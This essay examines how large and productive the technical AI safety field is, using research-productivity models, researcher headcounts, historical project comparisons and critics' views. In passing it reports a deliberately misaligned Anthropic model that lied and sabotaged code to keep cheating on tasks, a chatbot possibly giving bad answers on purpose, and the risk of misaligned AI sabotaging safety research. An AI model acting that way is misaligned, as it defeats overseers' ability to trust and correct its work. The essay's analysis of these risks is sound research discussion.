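The case for adjusting treats youth as a handicap. Research on other fields suggests that it may be an advantage, at least per person. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two parts:

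growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. That doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity per researcher is less than an eighteenth of what it was. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), a review of the dispute, cites their estimate that research productivity across the whole economy halves every 13 years. The number of researchers would have to grow by about 5.5% a year to make up for that.

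The usual explanation is that people find the easy ideas first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that when more people work at the same time, they are more likely to duplicate each other's work by accident. A third explanation is the "burden of knowledge", where each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. All three favour technical safety research in its early years, when many easy problems were still open, there were few people to duplicate each other's work, and a newcomer could read most of the literature. On this evidence, adjusting for the field's size and age should raise the expected output per person.

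*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) points out, however, that the data from Bloom and colleagues show ideas becoming harder to find only if additional researchers produce substantially more ideas, which the data don't establish. If extra researchers never contributed much, progress could stay steady as the workforce grew without ideas becoming harder to find. This may not matter much for judging a small field, because diminishing returns to extra people would also make the first few hundred researchers the most productive. A bigger problem is that Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth, and nobody has an equivalent figure for progress in safety.

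Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, offer a mathematical reason why large fields might do less per person. In their model, knowledge is like a ladder. Each of N researchers acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. A researcher on the highest rung anyone has reached climbs to a new one, and anyone lower down catches up by learning what the leaders know. When n researchers share the top rung, the chance that the next person to act is one of them is n/N. Starting with one person at the top, the chance that nobody has reached a new rung after n actions is:

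(1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × … × (1 − n/N) ≈ e^(−n²/2N)

This stays close to 1 until n gets near √N, so a new rung takes roughly √N actions. The whole field performs N actions per unit of time, so it adds about √(2N/π) rungs in that time.

The speed would be 13.3 rungs per unit of time with McAleese's 277 researchers in 2022, and 19.6 with his 604 in 2025. The number of researchers rises by 118% but the speed by only 48%, because researchers spend more of their time catching up. The share of actions that produce something new falls from 4.8% to 3.2%.

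That is the optimistic version of the model, in which everyone always knows who is ahead. In the pessimistic version nobody knows, and each researcher picks a random colleague to learn from. If they all spend half their time on new work, two researchers climb 0.72 rungs per unit of time, and the rate can't exceed 1.36 however many researchers there are. Nunn and colleagues also cite a study by Chu and Evans that found slower progress per person in larger fields, even among equally mature ones. This suggests that small size is an advantage apart from youth.

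The model assumes that all researchers work on a single line of research, but Arb Research divided technical safety into about 70 research agendas. If growth mostly adds new agendas, researchers might not interfere with each other much. In 2022, commenters disagreed about whether growth was happening this way. One thought that almost all the current agendas were at least five years old and that newcomers were crowding into them, while another saw an explosion of new groups and agendas.

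There is also good reason to expect less output from the early years, because until recently safety researchers couldn't study anything resembling the systems they worried about. Aschenbrenner noted in 2023 that researchers could now run machine-learning experiments, whereas five years earlier they had relied much more on thought experiments. A researcher in 2015 had plenty of open questions but few ways to test an answer. Low output from that period is therefore only weak evidence about what the same people could do with today's models. I don't think we can say whether this handicap outweighed the advantage of an uncrowded field.

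### What one more researcher adds

How much a newcomer adds depends on the shape of the returns. If output is proportional to the number of researchers, one more adds as much as the average researcher produces. If output grows with √N, as in the optimistic model, one more adds about half the average:

1 ÷ (2√N) = ½ × (√N ÷ N)

If returns are logarithmic, as most arguments from neglectedness assume, one more researcher in a field of N adds 1 ÷ ln(N) of the average output per researcher, or about 16% at 604 researchers. Someone who divides the field's output by its headcount to decide whether to join could therefore overestimate their contribution by a factor of six.

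Differences between individual researchers may matter even more. Nunn and colleagues mention Price's Law, according to which half of a field's output comes from the square root of the number of its contributors, or about 25 people in a field of 604. Most newcomers would then add less than the average, but one who joined those 25 would add far more.

Newcomers can also take up other people's time. The commenter who saw few new agendas said that top researchers often complained about this, and that some of the people most likely to make progress were busy dealing with newcomers. He also said that companies facing a hard technical problem tend to assign a few of their best people rather than 10,000. The original poster replied that 150 was very unlikely to be the ideal number, and that more people would explore more directions. Both could be right if the field could use many more researchers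 but can only absorb them slowly.

Aschenbrenner wanted to recruit excellent machine-learning researchers and suggested billion-dollar projects. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected to treating this as a problem where one can simply spend money and attract better talent. He also accused Aschenbrenner of misrepresenting existing researchers' beliefs. If existing researchers have misunderstood the problem, as Aschenbrenner claims, recruits who learn from them might make the same mistakes.

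### Whether the work will be finished in time

*How hard a problem is alignment?*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, is one of the few attempts to quantify whether the field has made enough progress. The author guesses that the field is about 10% of the way to solving alignment, or perhaps 20% excluding laborious detail work that AI systems could help with. He hopes for at least five more years before AGI.

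He also assumes that the field will keep growing by 20% a year, a figure based on McAleese's. Under steady growth, the total work ever done grows at the same rate as the workforce, so after five years:

20% growth: 10% × 1.2^5 ≈ 25% finished

30% growth: 10% × 1.3^5 ≈ 37% finished

The 30% is the growth rate between McAleese's two direct counts, and using it makes the forecast noticeably better. The author proposes raising growth to 50% a year from now on, which would bring the field about 40% of the way. The work would not be finished in time under any of these assumptions unless the field is already much further along than 10%.

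His calculation treats every person-year as equally useful. If the speed of progress instead grows with the square root of the workforce, 20% growth leaves the field at 16% after five years, and 50% growth gets it to only 18%. Doubling the rate of recruitment, which looks very worthwhile under his assumption, then looks almost pointless.

The author calls the 10% a gut feeling. A commenter objected that a person-year today achieves more than one did a century ago because of better tools and faster communication. The author answered that most of the progress behind his 10% came from the last five years, so the estimate already reflected them. He expects AI to speed up the work but doesn't want AI systems to finish it unsupervised, because a misaligned system could sabotage this kind of research.

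### Comparisons with historical projects

A commenter on McAleese's 2025 count compared it with the number of people working on climate change, citing 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in the UK alone. McAleese replied that the right comparison is hard to choose, because the Apollo programme involved about 400,000 people while one person discovered the law of gravitation. He listed four more recent projects, each with a few thousand researchers or engineers, and concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

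*How hard a problem is alignment?* makes a similar comparison in person-years. The comparison includes P versus NP, the unsolved mathematical question of whether every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve.

| Project | Estimated effort | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Law of gravitation | 1 person | McAleese |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | About 2,000 researchers, plus 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics | McAleese |
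| Human Genome Project | About 3,000 researchers | McAleese |
| ITER fusion experiment | About 2,000 engineers and scientists, 5,000 people in total | McAleese |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider | About 3,000 researchers on site, 15,000 collaborators | McAleese |
| Apollo programme | About 400,000 people | McAleese |
| P versus NP, still unsolved | 3,000–6,000 person-years | *How hard a problem is alignment?* |
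| Steam engine safety, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 person-years | *How hard a problem is alignment?* |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million person-years | *How hard a problem is alignment?* |

Both sets of numbers have weak sources. McAleese got his by asking ChatGPT to search the web, and the figures in person-years are rough estimates by Claude. For safety research itself, *How hard a problem is alignment?* gives a range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, based on asking both chatbots several times. The two models' answers barely overlapped, and the paper raises the possibility that one of them was deliberately giving bad answers. Using McAleese's stricter definition, Claude gave 5,000 to 7,500, about twice what the count of technical FTEs implies. That estimate may have included governance staff.

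McAleese's list also consists mostly of projects that people know about because they succeeded. A fair sample would include large efforts that failed. ITER has been running since 2006 and is still unfinished, so it doesn't show that a few thousand people were enough. The genome project had a clearly defined product, and its researchers could check whether they had sequenced a stretch of DNA correctly, whereas safety researchers don't agree on what a finished solution would look like. The list gives the number of people on each project but not how long they worked. If 3,000 researchers worked on the genome project throughout its 13 years, they put in up to 39,000 person-years, more than ten times as many as McAleese's counts imply for technical safety.

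Steam engine safety had taken 3,600 person-years by about 1870, when engineers had the safety valve and much of thermodynamics but still had at least three quarters of the work to do. Rocketry reached the same total in about 1945, when the V-2 was the state of the art. The author thinks AI safety is further along than rocketry was then, but not as far along as steam, and concludes that alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe and easier than reaching the Moon. The comparison is a reasonable way to organise an intuition, but it isn't independent evidence because it depends on his own sense of how far AI safety has got.

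Counting people is of limited use for a problem like P versus NP, because few mathematicians are qualified to work on it and a tenfold budget would probably not create many more. If alignment needs a comparable conceptual breakthrough, most of the person-years so far may have been wasted or only exploratory. The author doubts this. He expects safety to come from many layers of precautions, as in aviation, and thousands of people can easily divide that kind of work.

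Someone replied to McAleese that a few thousand people might be enough, but that having too few would be a much worse mistake than having too many. A shortage could contribute to a catastrophe, while an unnecessary researcher costs a salary. This is a good argument for recruiting more people than the best estimate of what the field needs, though it is weaker if the extra people slow down the others or speed up the development of dangerous systems.

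### Critics who see little progress despite the growth

John Wentworth, the prolific independent researcher in McAleese's forum data, thinks the field's growth has mostly gone to the wrong work. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024, he compares researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He had hoped the field would mature and progress much faster, and he describes that hope as basically dead.

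Wentworth explains the problem with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep supporting him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their work matters. Wentworth adds that many newcomers turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing it. He blames recruitment through university clubs, and thinks real progress takes roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD.

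If Wentworth is right, output per researcher is a bad measure of progress, because the field selects for people who produce visible output. *Below the Surface* (2026) describes a similar problem in other sciences, where funding, researchers and papers grow together but breakthroughs don't keep pace. But Wentworth assumes that most researchers work on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He also concedes that his selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones.

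Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed other people's research plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* and concluded that the wider field was "basically not working on this particular hard problem". He worried that methods that work on weaker systems may fail once systems become far more capable. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is less critical of current methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in late 2025, he wrote that most language models were already pretty well aligned, but he still considered the overall problem unsolved.

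The best reply to these critics is that work on current models has solved or weakened problems that once looked fundamental. *How hard a problem is alignment?* reviews recent research and finds that old concerns have dropped away one by one, while new ones have appeared only occasionally. One old concern is that people will have only one chance to get alignment right. In 2025, Anthropic deliberately trained a model badly, using its own production training tasks. The model behaved well most of the time but was obsessed with cheating on its tasks, and would lie or sabotage code to keep doing so. Researchers can use such models to practise detecting misalignment many times before a failure would be catastrophic, which partly answers the concern.

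Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The following month, David Dalrymple of ARIA lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. These are only two people, and the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

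This reply is a good answer to the claim that the field has achieved nothing, but a weaker one to Soares, whose concern is about systems far more capable than today's. Wentworth has argued elsewhere that researchers get no feedback on the most dangerous failures, so a field that follows good feedback will miss them. Someone responded that machine learning still makes good progress despite being a huge, largely publicly funded field. But machine-learning researchers can usually measure whether a new method works.

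The critics' own description of the field also strengthens the case for adjusting. McAleese's 2025 list has 12 active FTEs in agent foundations and at the Alignment Research Center, the work closest to what Wentworth and Soares want. If only a dozen people, or even a few dozen, work on the hardest problems, slow progress is unsurprising and is weak evidence that those problems are intractable. But the growth of the wider field is then little reason for optimism, since this small group may not have grown with it.

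### Whose work counts

The claim that the field is small depends on counting only people who work "directly" on the risk. David Krueger, whose research group is on McAleese's list, has objected that this discounts other researchers whose work is useful.

Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Aschenbrenner's post, gave the example of a friend who was doing a doctorate on how machine-learning systems behave in situations unlike their training data. The friend barely knew the safety community and wouldn't have called himself a safety researcher, but Guthmann thought his work sounded a lot like safety research. Another commenter suggested that the friend might just be doing the ordinary checks that make models perform better.

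If Krueger is right, the field has had more help than its headcount suggests, so it is harder to excuse a short list of results by saying that almost nobody has tried. How much more help it has had depends on how heavily to discount less direct work, which Leech and his critics couldn't agree on.

Defenders of the field can make the opposite mistake and credit a small group with everyone's results, for example by dividing all safety papers by McAleese's headcount. Lists of recent breakthroughs have the same problem. *How hard a problem is alignment?* counts better reinforcement learning as progress on alignment, but says that much of this work comes from people whose employers class them as capabilities researchers. It is inconsistent to say that only 600 people have worked on the problem and then credit them with the work of thousands.

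Some of the output may also have made the problem more urgent. RLHF, for example, helped turn chatbots into products whose revenue funds more powerful ones. Miller worries that the promise of a technical solution also encourages companies to move faster. Even the reader who wrote that humanity hadn't yet tried to solve alignment thought it plausible that the whole field had done more harm than good so far. If safety research does more harm by bringing dangerous systems closer than it does good by making systems safer, its net output is negative, however few researchers the field has. The reader argued that one more safety researcher could do little additional harm, since 100,000 people were already working on capabilities. By the same reasoning, the early safety researchers could have done the most harm, because far fewer people were working on capabilities when they started.
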